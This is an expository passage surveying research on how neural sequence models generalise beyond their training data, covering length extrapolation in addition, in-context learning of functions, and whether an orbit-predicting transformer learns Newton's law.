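Bau and Andreas (2021), in *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, tried to predict what models do after an unexpected token. They used histories whose last word is very unlikely after the earlier ones, such as "Let him easter", and compared two simple predictors. The local predictor uses only the last word and gives the words that usually follow "easter". The global predictor ignores the last word and gives the words that usually come two places after "let him".

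Models' predictions were closest to a log-linear mixture of the two:

p(next) is proportional to p_global(next)^λ₁ × p_local(next)^λ₂

Suppose the local predictor gives three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the global one gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A plain average gives 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. The log-linear mixture with both weights at one half gives 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31, so the second word, which fits both cues reasonably well, gets the highest probability.

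Bau and Andreas trained recurrent networks and small transformers on English, Finnish, Mandarin and random regular languages. The local predictor was closer to the models' behaviour in English and the regular languages, and the global one was closer in Finnish and Mandarin. Neither word order nor the complexity of word forms explained the difference. The mixture sometimes predicted a model's output almost as well as a second network that differed only in its random starting weights. However, Bau and Andreas used the test cases to choose the mixture's weights, which gave it an advantage.

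Noise during training slightly shifted the balance between the local and global predictors. Swapping random input words made the global predictor more accurate, although in natural languages this may only mean the models relied less on any context. Dropout, which sets random parts of a network's internal state to zero, made the local predictor more accurate. Bau and Andreas also proved that a simpler class of models must behave roughly like the mixture if local and global cues are each informative alone, but the bound is loose and neural networks may not meet its assumptions.

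A model can combine local and global cues without keeping a rule. In the language of a's and b's, the last letter of aaba is unexpected. The local predictor continues as it would after any a, and the global predictor ends the string because aab needed only one more letter. Neither accounts for the two more b's that the string now needs.

### Why longer sums fail

People agree in advance on the right answer to an addition problem, but a finite set of sums still fits more than one rule. The philosopher Saul Kripke (1982) imagined someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Those sums fit both ordinary addition and "quus", a rule that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Both 125 and 5 are therefore consistent with the data as answers to 68 + 57.

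Barman, Naim and Asher compare language models to this person in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026). They trained Llama-3.2-1B further on sums of numbers with up to 15 digits. It got 94.4% of new sums right at those lengths, but 0.1% with 16 or 17 digits. Lucie-7B, which trained on numbers with up to 30 digits, fell from 98.6% to 13.6% when the numbers were one or two digits longer than that, and to 2.3% when they were three or four digits longer.

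Accumulated errors can't explain such a sudden drop. A model that got each digit right 99.6% of the time would get about 94% of 15-digit answers right and about 93% of 17-digit ones.

Suppose a model has trained on numbers of up to three digits and must now add 5,847 and 4,153.

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7 + 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
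| Tens | 4 + 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 8 + 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | 5 + 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The last carry in 5847 + 4153 makes the answer 10,000. The fourth column follows the same rule as the other three, but the model has to find the right digits before it can add them. Many experiments write numbers with the ones digit first, so this sum becomes 7485+3514=00001. With two n-digit numbers, the digits needed for each column are n + 1 and 2n + 2 places before the answer digit, which is 4 and 8 places for three-digit numbers but 5 and 10 for four-digit ones. A model that stored only the distances for shorter numbers would add the wrong digits.

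Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, tested unfamiliar distances separately from unfamiliar lengths. Their transformers learned to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, then had to copy after other delays, always within a window of 256 tokens. Nevermann and Gros compared several ways of encoding each token's position. The most common one, RoPE, rotates a token's internal vectors by an angle that depends on its position. RoPE did worst outside the trained delays, and models with no position encoding did best. These models can still infer token order because each token draws only on earlier ones. Training on a wider range of delays helped, but with diminishing returns.

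Carries are a separate difficulty in addition. The sum 5,847 + 4,152 is 9,999, but 5,847 + 4,153 is 10,000, so raising the last digit of one number by one can change every digit of the answer. A model that writes the leading digit first has to work out the whole chain of carries before its first token, so researchers often reverse the digits.

Long carry chains are rare in random sums, because a carry passes through a column only if its two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. Suppose a model works out each carry from the previous three columns alone, and assumes there is no carry if all three add up to 9. By a rough calculation, it would get more than 99% of random 20-digit sums right and about 96% of 100-digit ones, but it would leave the 1 off 10,000 when adding 9,999 and 1. An ordinary held-out test would hardly detect this shortcut. Accuracy would also fall gradually as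 sums got longer, so the sharp drops that Barman and colleagues found must have another cause.

### The end-of-sequence token

A model must also end its output at the right point. Training strings usually finish with a special end-of-sequence token, which the model learns to predict like any other token. The sum of two three-digit numbers has at most four digits, so a model trained only on these sums could learn to end every answer by the fourth digit.

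Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, found that learning to predict where a sequence ends can also damage the rest of the output. They trained LSTMs on nested brackets of two types, with and without an end token, then tested them on strings about ten times longer. They scored each model on how reliably it gave the correct type of closing bracket more than 80% of the probability it gave to all closing brackets.

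| Deepest nesting | Training lengths | Test lengths | With end token | Without end token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88–116 | 950–1,050 | 60% | 86% |
| 6 | 184–228 | 1,840–2,280 | 68% | 98% |
| 8 | 328–396 | 3,280–3,960 | 68% | 96% |

All the networks closed brackets perfectly at the training lengths. Newman and colleagues suggest that predicting the end forced the networks to track the string's length. In networks trained with an end token, the internal state drifted steadily with position, and on longer strings it moved beyond the range it had covered in training. VoXtream2, the speech model that began to rush near the length of its training clips, had a similar problem.

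Removing the end token also helped on SCAN when the researchers chose the best stopping point for every model. SCAN tests whether models can turn commands such as "walk left twice" into sequences of actions. About 80% of the longer examples in its standard length test use a type of command that is absent from training, so the test also measures how well models handle new combinations. For translation from German to English, the benefit of removing the end token was inconsistent.

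Without an end token, the model needs another way to determine when to stop. For the brackets, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal state could identify where a string could end, with 92% to 100% accuracy on the longer strings.

### Labelling the columns

One remedy is to help the model line up the digits with index hints, which put the same letter before matching digits, as in a6b7c5 + a1b6c3 = a7b3c9, with the ones digit first. In a survey of methods, *Position as Probability* (2025) reports that models trained on up to 40 digits with these hints and a position encoding called FIRE reached 99% accuracy at 100 digits. But the result depended on the random seed, and in some training runs accuracy fell to 0% by 90 digits.

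McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, replaced the letters with Abacus embeddings, learned codes that mark each digit's column. After training on up to 20 digits, their models reached up to 99% accuracy at 100 digits. A network cannot use a code it has never trained on, so the researchers started the column numbers in each training batch at a random value from 1 to 100. A 20-digit sum might use codes 75 to 94, for example. By the end of training, the network had trained on adding and carrying with every code needed for a 100-digit sum.

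Reusing the same layers several times and feeding the input back in at each pass raised average accuracy on longer sums from 92.9% to 99.1%. Repeating layers suits addition because longer sums repeat the same step. However, *Position as Probability* describes an earlier network of this kind that worked only when the number of repetitions was exactly right. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) therefore has the network learn when to stop repeating them.

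Column codes helped a pretrained language model less. Barman and colleagues added them to Qwen3-0.6B and trained it on sums with up to 20 digits. Its accuracy was 73% on sums with 21 or 22 digits and 34% on sums with 23 or 24, while the unmodified model scored 0% in both ranges. Their standard training set had 50,000 sums, while McLeish and colleagues used 20 million, which may explain much of the difference.

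### Writing out the steps

A scratchpad lets the model write intermediate steps before its answer. For 5,847 + 4,153, it could write the digits still to be added and the current carry after each step:

(5847, 4153, carry 0) → (584, 415, carry 1) → (58, 41, carry 1) → (5, 4, carry 1) → (0, 0, carry 1)

Each step needs only the one before it, so a longer sum takes more steps of the same kind. Barman and colleagues gave language models this procedure in the prompt, without training them on it. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit ones. An error rate of about 2.7% per step would give 87% and 39%, so accumulated errors could account for the decline. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 82% to 0%, much faster than it would at a constant error rate. Both are open models from 2024 and 2025, much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

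Qwen3-32B got 90 five-digit sums right but gave the correct steps for only 24 of them, so it must have reached most of the answers in another way. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model followed the procedure it was given.

In another experiment, Barman and colleagues trained models to report, after each number in a list, whether every number so far was positive. These models handled longer lists than models trained only on the final answer, but their accuracy also eventually collapsed.

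Writing more steps can even lead a model to learn the wrong rule. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares models that see their whole chain of reasoning with models that see only the current subproblem. The extra history can make a wrong rule easier to describe than the right one. In the addition above, for instance, a model that saw all the earlier steps could learn to stop after a certain number of steps instead of when no digits remained.

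### Training on self-generated answers

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary transformer with no position encoding on two million correct sums of up to 16 digits, written with the ones digit first. The model then answered 50,000 sums with 17 digits, and they trained it on those answers. They repeated this with one more digit each time, and the model became nearly perfect on sums of up to 100 digits. The same method extended copying from strings of 10 digits to more than 120.

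Training a model on its own answers works only if the model is already mostly right one digit beyond its training data, since its mistakes become training examples for the next round. For multiplication and mazes, too many mistakes built up. Lee and colleagues solved this by checking the answers' length and whether several models agreed on them, then discarding the suspicious ones.

Other recent work varies training time and training data. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) reports that transformers became worse at handling longer texts when trained for too long. With weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, performance on long texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps. Without it, performance peaked at 44,000 steps with a score 55% higher on a long-text benchmark, though the score later fell by almost half. Dropout greatly reduced this decline. *Quantitative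 Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) finds that, for the same total number of tokens, making training strings longer can help more than adding short ones.

### Who supplied the extension

The methods with the best results on longer sums all added something that the short sums did not contain.

| Method | Longest training sums | Tested at | Accuracy | What the designers added |
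|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints with FIRE | 40 digits | 100 digits | 99%, varying by seed | A matching letter for each column |
| Abacus embeddings | 20 digits | 100 digits | Up to 99% | Column numbers, with practice at high ones |
| Attention bias calibration | 6 digits | 50 digits | 100% | A fixed pattern for where the network looks |
| Self-generated answers | 16 digits | 100 digits | Nearly perfect | Longer questions, one digit at a time |

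Barman and colleagues write that the bias in the column codes "is doing most of the work", but they also point out that the codes contain no instructions for adding or carrying. The same codes would suit a rule that added each column without carrying, or one that kept the larger digit. The designers built in the fact that every column works the same way, but the network had to learn the rule for addition from short sums, and it then used that rule in sums five times as long.

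Suppose the true rule were quus-like, with ordinary addition up to the 20th column and no carrying after that. Every training sum of up to 20 digits would be the same as under ordinary addition, so McLeish and colleagues' network would learn ordinary addition and get most 100-digit sums wrong. It succeeds on real addition because its designers knew how addition continues. Any method needs a suitable inductive bias to do better than guessing on unseen inputs, so this help does not make the success worthless, but the designers deserve part of the credit.

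A better internal representation of numbers is not enough either. Barman and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B extra training on the structure of numbers. A simple classifier could then read the last digit of the sum from the model's internal state 84.8% of the time, up from 12.7%. Yet the model's addition accuracy was only 27% with one or two extra digits and 0.1% with three or four.

A conjecture by Zhou and colleagues may explain why some of these remedies work. As *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) summarises it, a transformer can extend a task to longer inputs if a simple enough program for the task exists in RASP, a language modelled on the operations a transformer performs. Column labels shorten such a program because it no longer has to count positions. RASP's resemblance to transformers is a reason to use it, whereas the theory of Mészáros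 and colleagues lacks such a reason for its choice of programming language. The conjecture predicts which rule a transformer will learn, but that rule may still be incorrect.

The self-trained model had no column labels, and nobody gave it the answer to a 17-digit sum. Its first correct answers at that length therefore extended addition by one digit without outside help. By the time it reached 100 digits, it had trained on its own 99-digit answers, so that step also extended addition by only one digit.

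## Relations inferred from the prompt

The transformers that learned addition applied the same rule to every prompt. A prompt can also contain examples of a function absent from the model's training data, and the model must then infer the function to predict the next value. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model adapts to the examples in its context while its weights stay the same.

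Suppose a model has trained on sequences of the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. Each sequence follows one line, y = wx, with a slope w between −1 and 1 and inputs x between −1 and 1. A user now gives the model the points (0.2, 1) and (−0.4, −2) and asks for the value at x = 0.6. Both points lie on the line y = 5x, so the answer is 3. Whether this requires a new relation depends on how one states the relation:

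- "Multiply x by 5" is new, because no training sequence followed it.
- "Divide an earlier y by its x, then multiply by the new x" holds in every training sequence, so the prompt is only a new input to it.

The prompt is unusual even as an input to the second relation. No y in training was larger in magnitude than its x, so a model that answers 3 has extended line-fitting beyond the range its training data covered. A prompt with a slope of 0.37 is an ordinary new input for line-fitting, because training covered the surrounding range, even if it never included that exact slope.

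*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes an unseen slope as a covariate shift, in which the right answer to each history stays the same. For a slope of 5, which is outside the training distribution's support, the right answer stays the same only because the experimenter has decided that every prompt follows a line.

### Linear functions with 20 inputs

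Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, designed the experiment that most later work builds on. Each x was a list of 20 numbers, and a list of 20 weights took the place of the slope:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

A small transformer was trained on 32 million sequences, each containing examples of a different linear relation. The inputs and the relation's weights were drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Twenty examples are enough to determine the weights, so least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, makes no error after 20. On a scale where always predicting zero scores 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

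Memorizing the training weights cannot explain this result, because a model that stored all 32 million sets and used the best one for each prompt would have an error of about 0.2.

Garg and colleagues then changed the prompts without retraining the model. With 40 examples, doubling the weights raised the error to only 0.0016, and tripling them raised it to 0.028. Scaling the inputs raised the error more, to 0.043 when the inputs were doubled and 0.58 when they were tripled. In another test, each input number kept the same sign throughout the examples, while the signs in the final question were random. The error was only 0.004, far lower than a method that copies from the nearest examples would achieve.

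A weight vector as large as a typical tripled one would turn up about once in 10²⁷ draws from the normal distribution used in training, so the training data contained nothing like it. Such weights were still technically possible, since a normal distribution has no upper limit. The model had extended linear regression some way beyond the weights it trained on.

### Mixtures of function families

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023), Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni trained the same kind of transformer on several families of functions at once. In one mixture, half the sequences used all 20 weights, and in the other half all but two were set to zero. The model identified the family from the examples and predicted almost as well as a model trained on that family alone.

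Another training mixture contained straight lines and cosine waves of various frequencies. The model could fit a line or a wave. The researchers also gave it examples from weighted sums of the two, constructed to be unlike anything it had seen in training. When both parts contributed substantially, its predictions were erratic.

The training data fit two procedures equally well. The model could classify each function as a line or a wave and then fit it, or it could fit a sum of a line and a wave, since a pure line is a sum in which the wave has zero weight. The model behaved as though it had learned the first procedure, and the training loss did not favor the second.

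Yadlowsky and colleagues also varied the frequency of the waves. The average frequency was 1, and only about 100 of the billion training sequences were below 0.01 or above 5. The model did well on uncommon frequencies but failed on extreme ones. They concluded that in-context learning may depend more on what the pretraining data cover than on any general inductive bias of transformers.

### Steeper lines than in training

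In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) ran an experiment similar to the one with a slope of 5. They trained a transformer on lines y = ax + b, with a, b and x all drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, then tested it with a and b drawn from a wider range.

The third column shows the transformer's mean squared error divided by the mean squared error of always predicting zero. The error of always predicting zero is 4/9 of the square of the range's upper limit. The last column is for a method that averages the y values of nearby examples.

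| Range of a and b | Transformer's error | Relative to predicting zero | Averaging nearby examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 0.002% | 0.023 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 2% | 0.09 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 16% | 0.27 |
| −5 to 5 | 4.29 | 39% | 0.74 |
| −10 to 10 | 27.06 | 61% | 2.75 |

Least squares would be exact in every row. Averaging nearby examples, which doesn't use the fact that the function is a line, beat the transformer once the range reached 3. So the transformer was not doing linear regression in this regime, although its results between −1 and 1 looked just like it.

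Part of the reason is that most transformers rescale their last internal representation to a standard size before turning it into a prediction. Naim and colleagues prove that this caps the prediction at some fixed value, so no such network can follow a sloping line forever. These networks therefore cannot achieve what the paper calls distribution-independent in-context learning, which requires accurate predictions for every function in the family at every input. Because that standard is so strict, failing it is weak evidence about slopes just outside the trained range. The table is better evidence for those slopes.

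Removing the cap did not make the predictions correct. A new model trained without the final rescaling had an error of 5.11 on the range from −5 to 5, slightly higher than with the rescaling. Multiplying every y in a prompt by the same factor should multiply the prediction by that factor, as it does with least squares, but both models' predictions grew too slowly. The first layer's attention also narrowed to about two positions when the final x was far outside its trained range. Spreading the attention more evenly did not fix the errors, so the narrowing may be a symptom of the problem rather than its cause.

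An earlier paper, *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (Naim, Fouilhé and Asher, 2024), suggests that the size of the outputs matters more than the slope. Its model was trained on functions y = ax + b with a, b and x between −5 and 5, so no training output could exceed 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. Given examples of y = 9x, a steeper line than any in training, the model's predictions followed the line reasonably well up to about 30 and then went flat. Training on wider ranges raised this limit but made predictions less precise for small values.

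### How varied the training tasks must be

A wider range of training tasks can also change the kind of solution a model learns. Goddard and colleagues used functions with ten weights and kept each weight vector at length 1, so the possible functions formed the surface of a sphere. They trained each model only on functions within a certain angle of a fixed point, which they called the pole. An angle of 90 degrees covers half the sphere, and 180 degrees covers all of it.

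Models whose training region extended less than about 120 degrees from the pole did well inside that region and worse outside it. Models trained on wider regions did about equally well everywhere, even on the far side of the sphere, where the weights are nearly the reverse of those at the pole. The threshold was about the same in three dimensions as in ten, although a 120-degree region covers 75% of the surface in three dimensions and about 94% in ten. This suggests that the share of the surface covered doesn't explain the result.

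When a prompt contained only a few examples from the trained region, the narrowly trained models predicted better than least squares because they had learned which functions were likely.

Complete specialisation of this kind would prevent a model from extending the relation at all. In the example with slopes between −1 and 1, suppose that every y also contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Noise can be any size, so the training distribution now gives every prompt a positive probability and determines an answer. If a prompt contains 30 examples that follow y = 5x, the best estimate of the slope under the training distribution is about 0.99, which treats the rest of each y value as extraordinary noise. A model that fitted the training distribution perfectly would therefore predict about 0.6 at x = 0.6, while the experimenter expects 3.

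Goddard and colleagues compare transformers on the sphere with the optimal estimator for their training distribution. Models trained on angles of 45 degrees or more did better than that estimator on the far side of the sphere, because they had not fitted the training distribution perfectly. Their success came from the inductive bias of the transformer and its training, and a lower training loss could have made them do worse there.

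The number of training functions matters as well as their spread. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models, each on 4 to 2,048 functions. Models trained on too few functions failed on new ones even inside the trained region. Models trained on many functions succeeded only inside the trained region if it was narrow, but everywhere if it was wide. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the shift from memorising functions to learning new ones also occurs when the training functions are unevenly distributed, and that it does not depend on which functions are used for testing.

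Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, describe mathematically which new functions a model can handle. Suppose there are three inputs, and every training sequence follows either y = ax₁ or y = bx₂. The function y = 3x₁ + 4x₂ is new but in the span of the training functions, meaning one can build it by multiplying them by constants and adding the results. The function y = x₃ is outside the span.

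A simplified transformer, with one layer of "linear attention", can provably learn any function in the span of its training functions if the prompt is long enough. Outside the span, its predictions omit the part of the function that lies in untrained directions. If the new functions are at an angle θ to the span, the error is sin²θ times the error from always predicting zero, so it is a quarter as large at 30 degrees and equally large at 90. An ordinary small transformer behaved in much the same way in experiments.

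After training on multiples of three cosine waves, one wave at a time, the model could also fit sums of the three. This seems to conflict with the 2023 result, in which Yadlowsky and colleagues' model failed on sums of lines and waves. The results probably differ because the three waves had fixed frequencies, so the model only had to find three weights, while the 2023 model also had to find the frequency.

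The simplified transformer could solve the problem with a slope of 5. For a single input, its prediction has the form

prediction = m × (new x) × (average of x × y over the examples)

where m is a number learned in training. When x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average of x² is 1/3, so the average of x × y is w/3 and the best m for long prompts is 3. With a slope of 5, the prediction at x = 0.6 is 3 × 0.6 × 5/3 = 3. The same m works for a slope of 500, since every slope is a multiple of 1 and therefore in the span.

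Kwon and colleagues suggest that in-context learning seems to work outside the training distribution because the new functions lie in the span of the training functions. For ordinary transformers, this can be only part of the explanation. The steep lines that Naim and colleagues' models failed to learn were in the span of the training lines. The functions on the far side of Goddard and colleagues' sphere were also in the span of the training functions, because even a small region around the pole spans all ten dimensions. Being in the span did not help when the size or direction of the weights was too different from those in training.

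### Language models as pattern completers

Large language models can extend some relations they infer from a prompt without being trained specifically on functions. In the 2023 paper *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues turned sine waves into lists of whole numbers from 0 to 100 and had OpenAI's models continue them. Several models continued the waves almost perfectly, especially when the prompt showed five cycles instead of three.

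Context parroting could produce that result, but it would fail on another test, in which the wave grew steadily and the correct continuation included values higher than any in the prompt. The larger models could continue this wave too, although with more error when they had seen less of it. The new values were still numbers below 100, whose order a language model can learn from text.

Mirchandani and colleagues also tested rules for rearranging symbols. For example, a prompt might show "4 9 1" becoming "9 4" and "6 2 8" becoming "2 6", then end with "3 7 5" for the model to complete. The rule is to swap the first two symbols and drop the third, so the answer is "7 3". They replaced the digits with random tokens from the vocabulary, such as word fragments, to find out whether the models relied on familiar symbols.

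| Test of text-davinci-003 | Digits or ordinary tokens | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved in ARC, a set of 800 grid puzzles | 85 | 44 |
| Accuracy on computer-generated rules | 75% | 58% |

Some ARC puzzles may have been in the model's training text, which could explain part of the fall from 85 to 44. It can't explain the fall on the second test, because a program generated those problems for the study. The model had therefore learned rules that partly carried over to arbitrary symbols, but it applied them less reliably. The 75% figure is also generous, because in a sixth of the test settings the correct output was a copy of the input.

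In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and other language models example inputs and outputs from linear and nonlinear functions. On one difficult nonlinear function, Claude 3 predicted new values more accurately than several standard methods, including random forests and gradient boosting.

These results show that language models can use a prompt to fit functions and rules they weren't specifically trained on. The results can't show how far this goes beyond the training text, which contains tables of sines, worked regressions and many exercises in rearranging symbols. The small transformers are much less capable, but their designers know every function in their training data.

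### Whether every success is interpolation

A sceptic could use the same reasoning to dismiss any success. For any function a model predicts correctly, the sceptic could name a broader relation that held in training, such as "fit a line" or "continue the pattern", and call the function another input to it, which would make extending a relation impossible by definition.

However, naming a broader relation does not establish whether training covered the case. The table shows the results of this test for models trained on lines with slopes between −1 and 1, or on a mixture of lines and waves.

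| Prompt | As a particular function | As an input to a broader relation |
|---|---|---|
| A line with a slope of 0.37 | New | "Fit a line": covered by training |
| A line with a slope of 5 | New | "Fit a line": outside the trained range |
| Half line, half wave | New | "Fit a sum": training had no sums with both parts |

Only the first prompt becomes an ordinary new input. The objection is right about cases like this one, including Garg and colleagues' main result. Their model predicted functions it had not seen in training, but the functions' weights came from the training distribution, so the result is evidence that the model could apply linear regression to new inputs. The tests with doubled and tripled weights are the evidence that it could extend linear regression.

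Interpolation usually means staying inside the convex hull of the training data, and a slope of 5 is outside the hull of training slopes between −1 and 1. The far side of Goddard and colleagues' sphere is also outside the hull, since no point on a sphere is a weighted average of other points on it. A sceptic could still call a slope of 5 interpolation because it lies in the span of the training slopes, but a single training slope of 1 has every other slope in its span, including 500.

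A claim that a model has learned a broader relation can be tested against the model's outputs. If Naim and colleagues' transformer had learned to fit lines in general, it would have succeeded with steep ones, and it did not. "Continue the pattern" cannot be tested this way because it is so vague that it fits any output, including the wrong ones.

A claim that a model has extended a relation is therefore incomplete without the level at which the relation is stated and the regimes used in training and testing. For Naim and colleagues' model, the relation is "fit a line to the examples", and training covered coefficients between −1 and 1. The model extended this relation to coefficients between −2 and 2 with a relative error of 2%, but the error was 39% for coefficients between −5 and 5.

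## Accurate prediction without the physical law

When a model forecasts planetary motion well, people are tempted by a short argument:

1. The model predicts the sequence accurately.
2. So it has learned the law that produces the sequence.
3. So it will also predict accurately under new conditions.

The history of astronomy casts doubt on the step from 1 to 2. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton explained these paths by a force only decades later. With the Sun at the origin, every such ellipse satisfies

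r = p − ax − by

where x and y are the planet's coordinates, r is its distance from the Sun, and p, a and b are constants for that orbit. Three positions are enough to find the constants. Kepler's rule that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times then gives the later positions, without any mention of force or mass.

For a single planet and an unchanging star, the ellipse method and Newton's law give the same forecasts. But suppose a planet is on a circular orbit and its star suddenly loses half its mass. By Newton's law, the planet is now moving at exactly escape speed and will never return. The ellipse method, fitted to the planet's past positions, would still predict the old circular orbit.

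A model with the right equations can still make unreliable forecasts. This happened with the epidemic model that D'Amour and colleagues fitted, because early cases did not determine its parameters.

### A transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns the physical law behind them. They simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They turned each solar system into a sequence of tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens to predict the next position.

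On solar systems absent from training, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. In a 100-step rollout, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from repeating the last known position.

The transformer's forecasts generalised to new test systems drawn from the same distribution as the training systems. None of the tests required it to extend a relation to a new regime, such as a star heavier than any in training.

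### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues examined how the transformer adapted to new tasks to find out what it had learned. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that every learning method needs an inductive bias. A model that has learned the state of a system, such as the positions, velocities and masses of the planets, should therefore favour functions of that state when it learns a new task.

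A simple case is a counter on a line of five positions. It starts at position 1, and the tokens R and L move it right and left, while a third token leaves it in place. The histories R and RRL both end at position 2, while RR and RRRL both end at position 3. The probe works as follows:

1. Give each position a random output, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the pretrained model on 100 examples, each labelled with the output for the position where the history ends.
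3. Have the copy predict the outputs for other histories.
4. Repeat this 100 times, with new random outputs and a fresh copy of the model.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of histories across all the copies.

A model that relied on position would give R and RRL the same output in every copy, and R and RR the same output in about half, since two random outputs match half the time. A model that relied only on the last token would do the reverse, because R and RR both end in R while RRL ends in L.

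The probe therefore produces two scores. The first is high if histories that end in the same state get the same output, and the second if histories that end in different states get different outputs. Both are needed because a model that gave every history the same output would score perfectly on the first. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They ran the probe on the five-position line and on Othello, a board game in which the state is the arrangement of discs.

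| Pretrained model | Line, same state | Line, different states | Othello, same state | Othello, different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Before fine-tuning, every model's top prediction was a legal move 100% of the time in the line task and more than 99% of the time in Othello. Predicting legal moves is therefore poor evidence that a model will use the state in a new task. Pretraining lowered the transformer's score for telling different Othello boards apart, from 0.84 to 0.62.

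The training objective may explain this. Positions 2, 3 and 4 on the line allow the same three moves, so a model can predict the next token without distinguishing them, although it has to keep track of them to predict later tokens. In both settings, all five models were more likely to confuse two states that allowed the same moves.

Despite the scores, pretraining appears to have taught the models something about the board. In a separate test, Vafa and colleagues trained models to report which player had more discs. The pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an identical network without pretraining.

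An orbit's state is a list of continuous numbers, so the outputs were random linear functions of those numbers, and the probe measured whether the transformer made similar predictions for orbits in similar states. It often did not, and it also often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the orbit transformer to predict the force on a planet. Newton's law gives its strength as

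F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The first test used the eight planets of our solar system, with the correct force at 1% of the points on each orbit. The researchers scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. What remains is an arrow towards the Sun whose length depends on distance, yet the transformer's predictions were poor. A simple method that received the true state and averaged the two nearest labelled examples did well.

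In a larger test, the transformer learned from about 10,000 solar systems to predict the strength of the force. The researchers took five random samples of its predictions and ran symbolic regression on each, using a program to search for a short formula that fit that sample.

| Sample | Formula found |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
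| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas omit distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned model, which computes a single function. A more cautious reading is that no short formula fitted this function, so the search returned a different bad fit for each sample. The search itself worked, since it recovered Newton's law from the nearest-neighbour method's predictions in all five samples.

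The larger test also has a problem, because the transformer could not work out a planet's mass from its coordinates, whereas the nearest-neighbour method received the mass directly. The masses varied by a factor of 10,000, but a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, because the force on the planet increases in proportion to its mass. The researchers partly made up for this by including two labelled points from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. They recorded these bodies' positions relative to their common centre of mass, and such positions do reveal the masses. The search then returned m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong, so hidden masses can't be the whole explanation.

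Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model 450 positions along an orbit and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other points were poor, although Newton's law appears many times in the text such models train on.

### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it measures

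A bad result after fine-tuning could mean that the model never represented the force, or that fine-tuning overwrote the representation. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue for the second explanation in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026). They leave the pretrained network unchanged and train only a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal values, to predict a physical quantity. They then test the probe on systems with parameters outside the training range.

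In the replication of the orbit experiment, the linear probe's readings followed the inverse-square law with a correlation above 0.90, but this could fall to about 0.05 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned network had discarded quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass. This would fit the formulas in the table that leave out distance.

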